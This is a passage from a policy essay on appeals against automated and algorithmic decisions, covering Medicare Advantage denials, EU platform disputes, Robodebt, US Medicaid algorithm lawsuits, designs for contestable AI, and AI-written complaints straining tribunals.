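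Appeals are more common, and succeed far more often, in Medicare Advantage than in marketplace plans. Medicare Advantage plans are private and cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the plans wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Timing probably explains some of the difference. A patient waiting for a scan needs an answer now and has a doctor who wants to help, whereas a marketplace denial comes after the treatment and may concern only a bill.

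Patients do best in disputes over skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, covers 19 insurers. In June 2024 they refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The inspector general was concerned about the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed.

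In a letter of 14 July, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the insurer UnitedHealthcare had reversed 99.7% of these refusals on appeal. Some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked a document. Still, an insurer that reverses almost every refusal on appeal has good reason to review how it makes its initial decisions. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for these facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. The senators asked how many patients the company had refused again after they won an appeal over the same or similar care.

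UnitedHealthcare and other insurers maintain that a person makes every final refusal, so the decisions are machine-assisted, not fully automated. The subcommittee's earlier investigation found ways the insurers may have pressed employees to follow the machine's recommendations.

### Platform disputes in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can appeal to a platform when it removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users appealed in this way. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

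Even these internal appeals can be hard to file. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to simplify the process after preliminary findings by the European Commission. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of their global revenue.

A user who is still unhappy after an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body. This is usually free for her because the platforms pay, but the ruling isn't binding. Roughly 115 million internal appeals have failed, while the dispute bodies have reported only tens of thousands of cases. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company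 that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's success.

The next obstacle is that reviewers often can't see what they are supposed to review. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and accepted about 12,400, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72%), the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where the centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but got enough material to judge fewer than 150.

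Default rulings make it easy to misread the success rates, which vary a great deal with what people count.

| Appeals counted | Decided in the user's favour |
|---|---|
| Appeals to the platforms themselves | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including default rulings | 88% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 84.4% |

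The 88% and 84.4% figures partly measure how often platforms fail to cooperate. When a platform doesn't cooperate, a user can win by default without anyone independent reviewing her post.

An appeal also works only if the platform acts on the ruling. In disputes decided by User Rights, TikTok ended up treating the content as the body recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Meta does sometimes comply. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with both nipples blurred. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta put the photo back in March 2026.

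### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

People who know they have a strong case are more likely to appeal a refusal, so appellants are not a random sample of the people refused. If reviewers reverse 80% of the refusals that people appeal, it does not follow that 80% of all refusals are wrong.

Take an organisation that refuses a million people. Only 0.2% of them appeal, which makes 2,000 appeals, and reviewers who never make mistakes reverse 1,600. All of the following situations would produce exactly those figures:

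| Wrong refusals | Error rate | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Correctly refused people who appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.16% | 100% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.6% | 0.044% |
| 800,000 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the top row the organisation is excellent and its appeals office catches every mistake. In the bottom row it is a disaster, and 798,400 people live with a wrong refusal. The general relationship is

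e / (1 − e) = [r / (1 − r)] ÷ k

The error rate among all refusals depends on the reversal rate among appeals and on how likely wrongly refused people are to appeal compared with correctly refused people. When 80% of appeals succeed, the error rate is 10% if wrongly refused people are 36 times as likely to appeal, and 80% if both groups are equally likely to. Appeal records give the reversal rate, but they don't contain the information needed to work out this relative likelihood.

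Checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, can show how often refusals are wrong. The US health department's inspector general checked 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers refused in the first week of June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, estimates that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of refusals that year and won a little over 80% of those appeals.

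Together, these figures suggest that about 130 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong. People appealed 75 and won about 60, so some 70 wrong refusals stood because nobody challenged them. Applying the reversal rate to all 1,000 refusals would give 800 mistakes, about six times too many, while counting only the successful appeals would miss more than half of the mistakes. The estimate is crude, since the sample covers one week and some insurers may have reversed their decisions because they received new documents. It does suggest that patients were fairly good at knowing when to appeal, since they appealed wrong refusals at about 27 times the rate of correct ones.

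Reversal rates also depend on who reviews the appeals. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* summarises another of the inspector general's 2026 reports, on admission to rehabilitation hospitals. Patients won 43% of those appeals overall, but the rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. A low rate could mean that an insurer makes its refusals carefully or that it reviews them badly.

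### Giving way only to people who would appeal

Any organisation that can forecast appeals can take advantage of self-selection. Suppose the housing authority wrongly counts student loans as income, which costs 200 tenants £480 a year each. A hearing costs the authority £500, and any tenant who appeals on this point will win.

If the authority refuses a tenant whose probability of appealing is p, it can expect to pay p × (£480 + £500). If it gives way at once, it pays £480. A manager who cared only about money would give way whenever p was above 480/980, or 49%, and refuse everyone else. If 20 tenants are certain to appeal and the other 180 never would, the authority pays the 20 and keeps £86,400 a year that it owes the other 180.

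The authority's appeal statistics would then improve. Before the forecasts, the panel might have heard those 20 good appeals and five hopeless ones, and reversed 80% of the decisions. Now it would hear only the five hopeless appeals and reverse none, so the authority would appear never to make a mistake. The panel would also never get a case about student loans, so it could not rule that the authority shouldn't count them.

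There seems to be no documented case of an organisation predicting who is likely to appeal and conceding only to them. The nearest evidence comes from UnitedHealthcare, where a group of employees discussed in December 2022 using AI to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. At a follow-up meeting in January 2023, they noted how often patients appealed decisions about post-hospital care and won, and considered training a model on past appeals to flag similar cases.

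The group's stated goal was to avoid appeals by making the correct decision early. Using the model to find and fix the causes of wrong refusals would have helped every patient, but only rechecking the flagged cases would have left wrong refusals in place for patients who were unlikely to appeal. The employees also asked what reviewers could do to "change the outcome of the appeal", which might mean approving a request sooner or preparing a refusal that would hold up better. Their emails don't show which they meant, or whether the company ever built the model.

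Organisations reverse some decisions once somebody complains. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform reversed its decision at the start, before the dispute body ruled. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Eder and colleagues would like more of these early reversals, which are clearly better for the user than waiting. But the dispute body then does not rule on the substance, so the next person with the same problem has no decision to cite.

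### An error that survived its appeals

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty rule from 2015 to 2019, even as people kept winning appeals against it. The welfare department compared benefit records with annual tax data, spread each person's yearly earnings evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the averages didn't match the income the person had reported each fortnight. This method was unreliable for anyone with irregular work. A student who earned everything in the summer and properly claimed benefits in the winter would appear to have worked all year.

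From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department could have challenged these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions, but it accepted its losses and went on sending demands to other people. It gave up the method in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the federal court. By then it had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

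The appeals exposed the error, but mainly to the department and the tribunal. A person who received a demand in 2018 had no easy way of learning that others had already successfully challenged the same calculation. To keep using the rule, the department only had to settle with the people who complained and keep quiet about why they had won, which required no forecasting.

### What collective challenges won

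Groups can sometimes force wider changes that individual appeals don't. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* follows 43 public challenges to AI systems, including lawsuits, protests and complaints to regulators. The researchers coded 16 of them as ending with the organisation abandoning the disputed system or practice. They drew on news reports, earlier studies and a database of incidents, which all favour disputes that attracted attention, so the sample is self-selected, much as appellants are, and 16 out of 43 isn't a success rate for challenges in general.

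Arkansas adopted a scoring tool to decide how many hours of home care people would get through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 nearly half of the recipients lost a large part of their care. Officials defended the tool as "much more objective" than human assessors, and pointed out that some people's hours had gone up. Recipients sued with the help of legal aid groups. Records that the state had to disclose showed that the algorithm assigned too few hours and failed to account for particular medical conditions.

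Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system. It also argued that people had to finish their individual appeals before going to court, which would have made it harder to challenge the rule itself. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. Arkansas replaced the tool in 2019, and in 2023 it agreed to pay damages and to explain future cuts in detail.

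In Idaho, people won a challenge to an automated system, but the state was slow to make the changes it promised. They sued in 2012 over a formula that set their Medicaid budgets, which the state claimed was a trade secret. They argued successfully that nobody can contest a cut without knowing how the state calculated it. In a 2017 settlement, the state promised to replace the formula and improve appeal rights. In March 2025, a court held the state's health department in contempt for failing to do so and appointed an official to supervise it. The work was still unfinished in 2026, 14 years after the lawsuit began.

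Other gains later shrank. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, after a campaign by 26 local organisations. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that officers had got round the ban by asking others to run searches for them. That same year, the city's voters allowed police to use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

A few challenges succeeded within days. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places in England. Students protested, and the government went back to the grades their teachers had given. The harm was obvious, it was clear who had caused it, and a replacement was ready. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* finds that a strong coalition can't make up for the lack of a practical alternative or of a body able to enforce the result. The collective complaint that led to the Uber fine took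 six years, even though a body could enforce the result.

### Who finds the mistake

These figures are a reason not to rely on appeals alone. Appeals corrected fewer than half of the Medicare Advantage insurers' mistakes in 2019. If insurers had caught their mistakes before refusing anyone, they could have helped all of these patients and spared those who won their appeals the wait. Appeals also leave the work to people who are poorly placed to do it. In June 2024, insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents, who are likely to be among the frailest patients, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

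This is the best practical argument for accommodation, but it depends on an operator that can recognise its mistakes and wants to correct them. UnitedHealthcare and Australia's welfare department already had evidence of their mistakes, so neither needed a better forecast of who would object. UnitedHealthcare was reversing nearly every refusal that people appealed, and the department had the tribunal's rulings for more than two years before it stopped.

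Arkansas officials may have sincerely believed in the algorithm they used to set care hours, but it left out some conditions. Lawyers found the omission in the state's own records, which they could demand only because their clients knew the state had cut their hours. The state could have used a forecast to identify the families who would be angry about losing care and quietly restored their hours, but that would not have revealed the omission.

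## Using prediction while keeping the right to object

The housing authority can use its forecasts to find mistakes early and still let every tenant dispute any decision through its appeals office. To do both, it needs rules for when to ask a tenant, when to act without asking and when to wait.

### When to ask

One rule is to ask a tenant only when her answer is worth more on average than it costs to get. Suppose there is a 5% chance that her wage figure is out of date, and that using it would underpay her by £480 a year. If she would reliably correct it, asking is worth £24 on average. A message, a clerk's time and ten minutes of the tenant's time might cost £5, so the authority should ask. If the chance of a mistake is 0.5%, asking is worth only £2.40, and the authority should not ask.

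As in the off-switch game, an overconfident system will skip questions worth asking. The rule should cover only questions the authority asks. A tenant who writes in uninvited often knows something the calculation left out, so the authority should not use the calculation as a reason to ignore her letter.

A predicted objection can also be a reason to contact someone. The authority could have a clerk phone each tenant before changing any of the 75 flagged decisions. The clerk would read out the wages and household members that the system used and ask whether these details are correct. At 20 minutes a call, this would take 25 hours. It would avoid most of the 30 needless changes, and the clerk would hear the tenants' reasons.

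The calls don't help the five objectors the system missed. They also favour people who complain readily, unless the authority checks everyone else's file for each mistake it confirms. The authority should use forecasts only to start conversations. A forecast has replaced the hearing if a clerk can tell a tenant that she needn't appeal because the model predicts she will lose.

### Paying now, and waiting before doing harm

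The authority should make some corrections without waiting for a tenant to call. When payroll data show that a tenant has lost half her shifts, the authority can pay the new amount at once and send her a letter that gives both wage figures and explains how to dispute either. She gets her money as early as she would if the authority had corrected the payment without telling her, and she also learns about the mistake.

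The main danger is that the new figure is wrong too. If the authority later demands the money back, its quick correction will have put her in debt. It could promise not to reclaim money it paid by its own mistake, but then each quick correction would carry more financial risk for the authority, and cautious managers may go back to correcting payments slowly.

If someone could lose her home because of a decision, the authority should wait before acting on it. For example, it could notify the 200 tenants it suspects of secretly living with a partner and keep paying them for a month. If a tenant appeals within that month, the payments would continue until the panel rules. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court similarly required officials to offer a hearing before stopping basic welfare payments.

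If support is £600 a month, the first month costs £120,000. At 99% accuracy, £118,800 of this goes to tenants who were not entitled to it. Managers could fairly call that expensive. Defenders of the delay can answer that the authority may recover some of the money, whereas it can't easily give the two wrongly accused tenants their homes back. Delay also gives tenants a reason to bring hopeless appeals, so the panel has to hear these cases quickly. Tenants who don't open their post won't know about the deadline, so somebody should visit them before the month ends.

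### A reviewer whom the managers can't overrule

Under these rules, the managers still write the letters, set the thresholds and choose which decisions count as grave. A tenant who disagrees with them needs a review panel that doesn't work for them. She files her challenge, the panel takes the full record directly from the system, and the authority has to carry out the ruling by a fixed date. If a faulty rule caused the mistake, the authority reopens every other claim the rule affected. Councillors could fund the panel from a separate budget, so that managers can't shrink it after losing a case.

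This arrangement requires the authority to pay salaries and spend time on reviews. It fails if the reviewer can't see the evidence or enforce the ruling, as happened in many disputes with social media platforms. Reviewers may also make mistakes, or come to share the managers' outlook after years of working alongside them. A further appeal to a court can correct some of their mistakes but slows the process.

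### Auditing the tenants nobody flagged

Five of the 925 tenants the system didn't flag would object. To look for them, the authority could interview unflagged tenants at random, show them how it calculated their support and ask whether they disagree. This could reach people who would never appeal, but it is inefficient because almost everyone interviewed would have no objection.

| Tenants interviewed | Chance of finding at least one of the five | Chance of finding all five |
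|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | about 0.001% |
| 200 | 71% | 0.05% |
| 417 | 95% | 2% |
| 916 | almost 100% | 95% |

The first figure comes from multiplying the chances that each of the five people is left out of the sample. The chance is 825/925 for the first person, 824/924 for the second, and so on, which gives a 56% chance that the audit misses all five.

Finding no objectors in the sample is also weak evidence that the forecasts are good. If the system had missed 25 objectors instead of five, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Managers who find none can be fairly confident that the system missed fewer than 50, but not that it missed none.

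The authority can do better if it knows which kinds of objectors its system tends to miss. In the earlier breakdown, four of the five missed objectors had irregular work. If 100 of the unflagged tenants have irregular work, interviewing all of them finds those four. The fifth has a regular job, so the authority would learn of her objection only through random interviews or her own complaint.

However large the audit is, it can't replace an open appeals office. A tenant whose hours fall in October needs help that month, whether or not she is in the next sample. An open office also lets the five identify themselves without anyone interviewing the other 920. But the office hears only from people who are willing and able to complain, and the audit can estimate how many others the office is missing.

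### Designs that let people argue with the system

Researchers have proposed building contestation into AI systems from the start. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) drew on agonistic pluralism, a political theory that treats conflict as a normal part of democracy. They made an infographic to help designers picture a public AI system as an arena for disputes, in which challenges also improve the system. In five workshops, 18 practitioners used it to redesign an existing system and produced ten concept designs. The workshops tested whether the infographic helps designers, but not whether a citizen could use one of the designs to overturn a decision.

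Other researchers build systems that set out their reasoning as arguments, each with a strength between 0 and 1, so that people can attack a particular premise. Suppose the authority's system has to decide whether an adult son belongs to his mother's household, and the claim that he does starts with a score of 0.5. He sleeps there three nights a week, which supports the claim with strength 0.6, but he rents a room elsewhere, which counts against it with strength 0.4. One common scoring method takes the difference, 0.2, and raises the score by that fraction of the gap between 0.5 and 1. The score becomes 0.6, and the system counts him as part of the household.

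His mother then argues that he sleeps there only because he works night shifts nearby. If her argument has strength 0.5, it halves the strength of the argument about where he sleeps, from 0.6 to 0.3. The case against counting him is now 0.1 stronger than the case for counting him, so the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the system no longer counts him.

She can see exactly which premise changed the result, but the result depends on the score of 0.5 that somebody gave her argument. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public prototype for yes-or-no questions. A language model proposes the arguments and their strengths, and users can add arguments or change the model's confidence with a slider. The paper reports no test with users. A slider suits someone checking her own reasoning, but in a dispute over money each side would push it in its own favour, so an independent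 reviewer would have to set it.

A correction in that prototype affects only the case at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, which builds a shared set of arguments from policy documents. When a user corrects an argument, the correction applies to every later case where it is relevant. The mother's point about night shifts could then help other families without their having to appeal.

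ArgEval was tested on treatment recommendations for 360 synthetic patients with brain tumours. Its best version matched 88% of the answers from a set of rules that an oncologist had reviewed, about as many as an ordinary language model did, while its worst matched 44%. Contesting a single case reportedly improved the system's performance substantially. A mistaken correction would spread just as widely as a correct one, so somebody has to check each correction before it takes effect.

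In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start from the outcome a user wants and calculate the weight each link between arguments would need to produce it. Their algorithm succeeded on all their randomly generated examples, though they had chosen targets they knew were reachable. They left user studies for future work. The method can show a tenant how the weights would have to change for her to win, but not whether they should change. Managers could also use the algorithm to find weights that produce a refusal.

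Putting a whole body of rules into this form is also hard. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that an earlier formal framework needs a complete logical specification of the norms behind a decision and a ranking of the arguments by strength. An authority that could supply both could already resolve most of its difficult cases.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by Gilad Abiri, proposes changes to institutions more than to software. Abiri wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow. Organisations would have to answer every substantial point by a published deadline, and a missed deadline wouldn't count as a refusal. Reviewers would have guaranteed access to the record, including information about the model where a decision depends on it, and the organisation couldn't choose which cases they hear. Abiri warns that without such powers, people learn from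 appeals that the process is a performance.

A register would have helped in the Robodebt affair, where people kept successfully challenging the same calculation without others finding out. But Abiri's proposal is untested, and none of the software experiments involved people disputing decisions about their own lives. The evidence so far shows that designers can plan for contestation and that programs can recalculate after a challenge, but not whether tenants would win more of the appeals they deserve to win.

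### Emergencies

Suppose sensors detect a gas leak in a block of flats, and the authority orders everyone out. A tenant who objects can't be allowed to delay the evacuation, so she has to contest the order afterwards. American law has long accepted this. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let officials seize and destroy food they believed was rotten without holding a hearing first, because the owner could sue later.

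Critics of emergency powers worry that officials will call too many things emergencies, and that a later hearing can't undo some harms. If the food in Chicago was sound, the owner could at best recover its value. So the authority should have to justify the evacuation to the panel within, say, three days, and let people return if it can't. If the system predicts that a tenant will refuse to leave because she depends on an oxygen machine, staff can bring a portable one.

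### People who can't decide for themselves

A tenant with advanced dementia may object to a new payment arrangement because she believes that her late husband still pays the rent. Doing as she asks might harm her, but the authority shouldn't ignore her distress, just as the argument against letting a toddler see the car's off switch is about obeying the toddler and doesn't justify ignoring a child who is crying. Her right to object should take a different form, in which somebody independent of the authority finds out what is upsetting her and challenges the decision for her if necessary.

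The harder problem is who decides that she lacks capacity. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show it. The UN committee on the rights of disabled people went further in 2014, calling on governments to replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with ones that support them in deciding for themselves. Critics reply that some people can't form or express a choice even with support, so someone has to decide for them.

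Both sides have reason not to let the housing system judge whether a tenant is capable, because a preference model that leaves out her reasons could label her incapable.

### Objections that hurt other people

When a tenant disputes her own wage figure, the delay mostly affects her, but if she disputes a plan to replace the lifts, neighbours who use wheelchairs may be stuck upstairs until the dispute ends. Those neighbours also need a chance to reply.

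Banner (2024) is an independent review of legal challenges to major infrastructure projects in the UK. Objectors had three attempts to get a court's permission for a challenge. Banner called this excessive and recommended one or two, but found no convincing case for narrowing the rules on who may bring a challenge. This seems the right way to limit objections that delay things others need, because it stops people from repeatedly reopening a question while still letting everyone object. But with fewer attempts, some good challenges will fail, because a second or third judge sometimes notices what the first one missed.

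### Bad faith and complaints written by AI

Writing a long, legally fluent complaint used to take skill or money, and now a chatbot can do it in seconds. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in requests to AI. Some lawsuits in German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people in the dataset seem to have acted in good faith, but some in Brazil sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups in the United States challenged voter registrations in bulk.

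A person who forges a document should lose the claim that depends on it. Screening people for bad faith in advance is riskier. Suppose 20 of 1,000 appeals contain forgeries, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest appeals. It would flag 18 forged appeals and 49 honest ones. The authority could reasonably use these flags to decide whose documents to check, but if it rejected every flagged appeal, most of those rejected would be honest. Courts in England can require persistent litigants to get permission before bringing new claims, but only after judges have found earlier claims to be totally without merit.

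The number of cases is a problem even when everyone is honest. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president said the "only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause. *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. People in England and Wales made 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI.

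The judges may be right, but nobody has measured how much of the increase AI explains. Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that somebody had already blamed on AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Tomlinson and Meers (2026) ask for better evidence in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* and add that a surge may reveal how many people the system used to shut out. Many of the new claims may also deserve a hearing. Local Government Lawyer's *Number of judicial review applications at “highest” since 2017, Government data shows* reports that judges had considered permission in 170 cases from late 2025 and found 21 (12%) totally without merit. Many of the others may still have been weak.

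Governments can introduce fees quickly, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work. But fees deter poor people most, whether or not their complaints are good. Limits on the number of complaints per person don't help with 4,000-page letters. Checking people's identity makes it harder for one person to pose as hundreds, but some tenants will struggle to prove who they are online. Brennan reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) that Ireland's data protection regulator, also facing a surge, has asked people to keep submissions "short and to the point".

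A length limit is a good first step for the housing authority, with help for tenants whose cases need more space. If 300 tenants send nearly identical letters about the lodger rule, the panel could hear three representative cases and apply its ruling to the rest, while letting anyone whose facts differ ask for a separate hearing. The other tenants would lose the chance to speak for themselves, but they would get an answer much sooner. The authority should not treat a letter as an abuse just because a tenant used AI to write it, since the authority uses AI itself to decide claims.

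Making complaints easier also makes the authority's forecasts less reliable. The system was trained on ten years of files from a period when an appeal could take six hours of form-filling. If a chatbot cuts that to ten minutes, tenants who used to give up will start to object, and the system will underestimate how many tenants object until it has been trained on newer appeals.

### Being asked too often

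An authority could consult its tenants so often that consultation becomes useless. If it asked all 1,000 tenants to confirm two decisions a month, it would send 24,000 requests a year, and most people would soon approve them without reading them. Doctors face a similar problem with prescribing software. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors learned to dismiss the alerts partly because many were irrelevant to the patient.

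The remedy is to ask less often without making it harder to object. Tenants could choose what they want the authority to ask them about, such as any change that lowers their support, and let it handle the rest. Critics can reply that most people never change their settings, so this could become silent accommodation again. To prevent that, the authority could send every tenant a short yearly list of the changes it made without asking, and let her dispute any of them. If she ignores the list, the authority shouldn't treat her silence as agreement or as a reason to refuse a later appeal.
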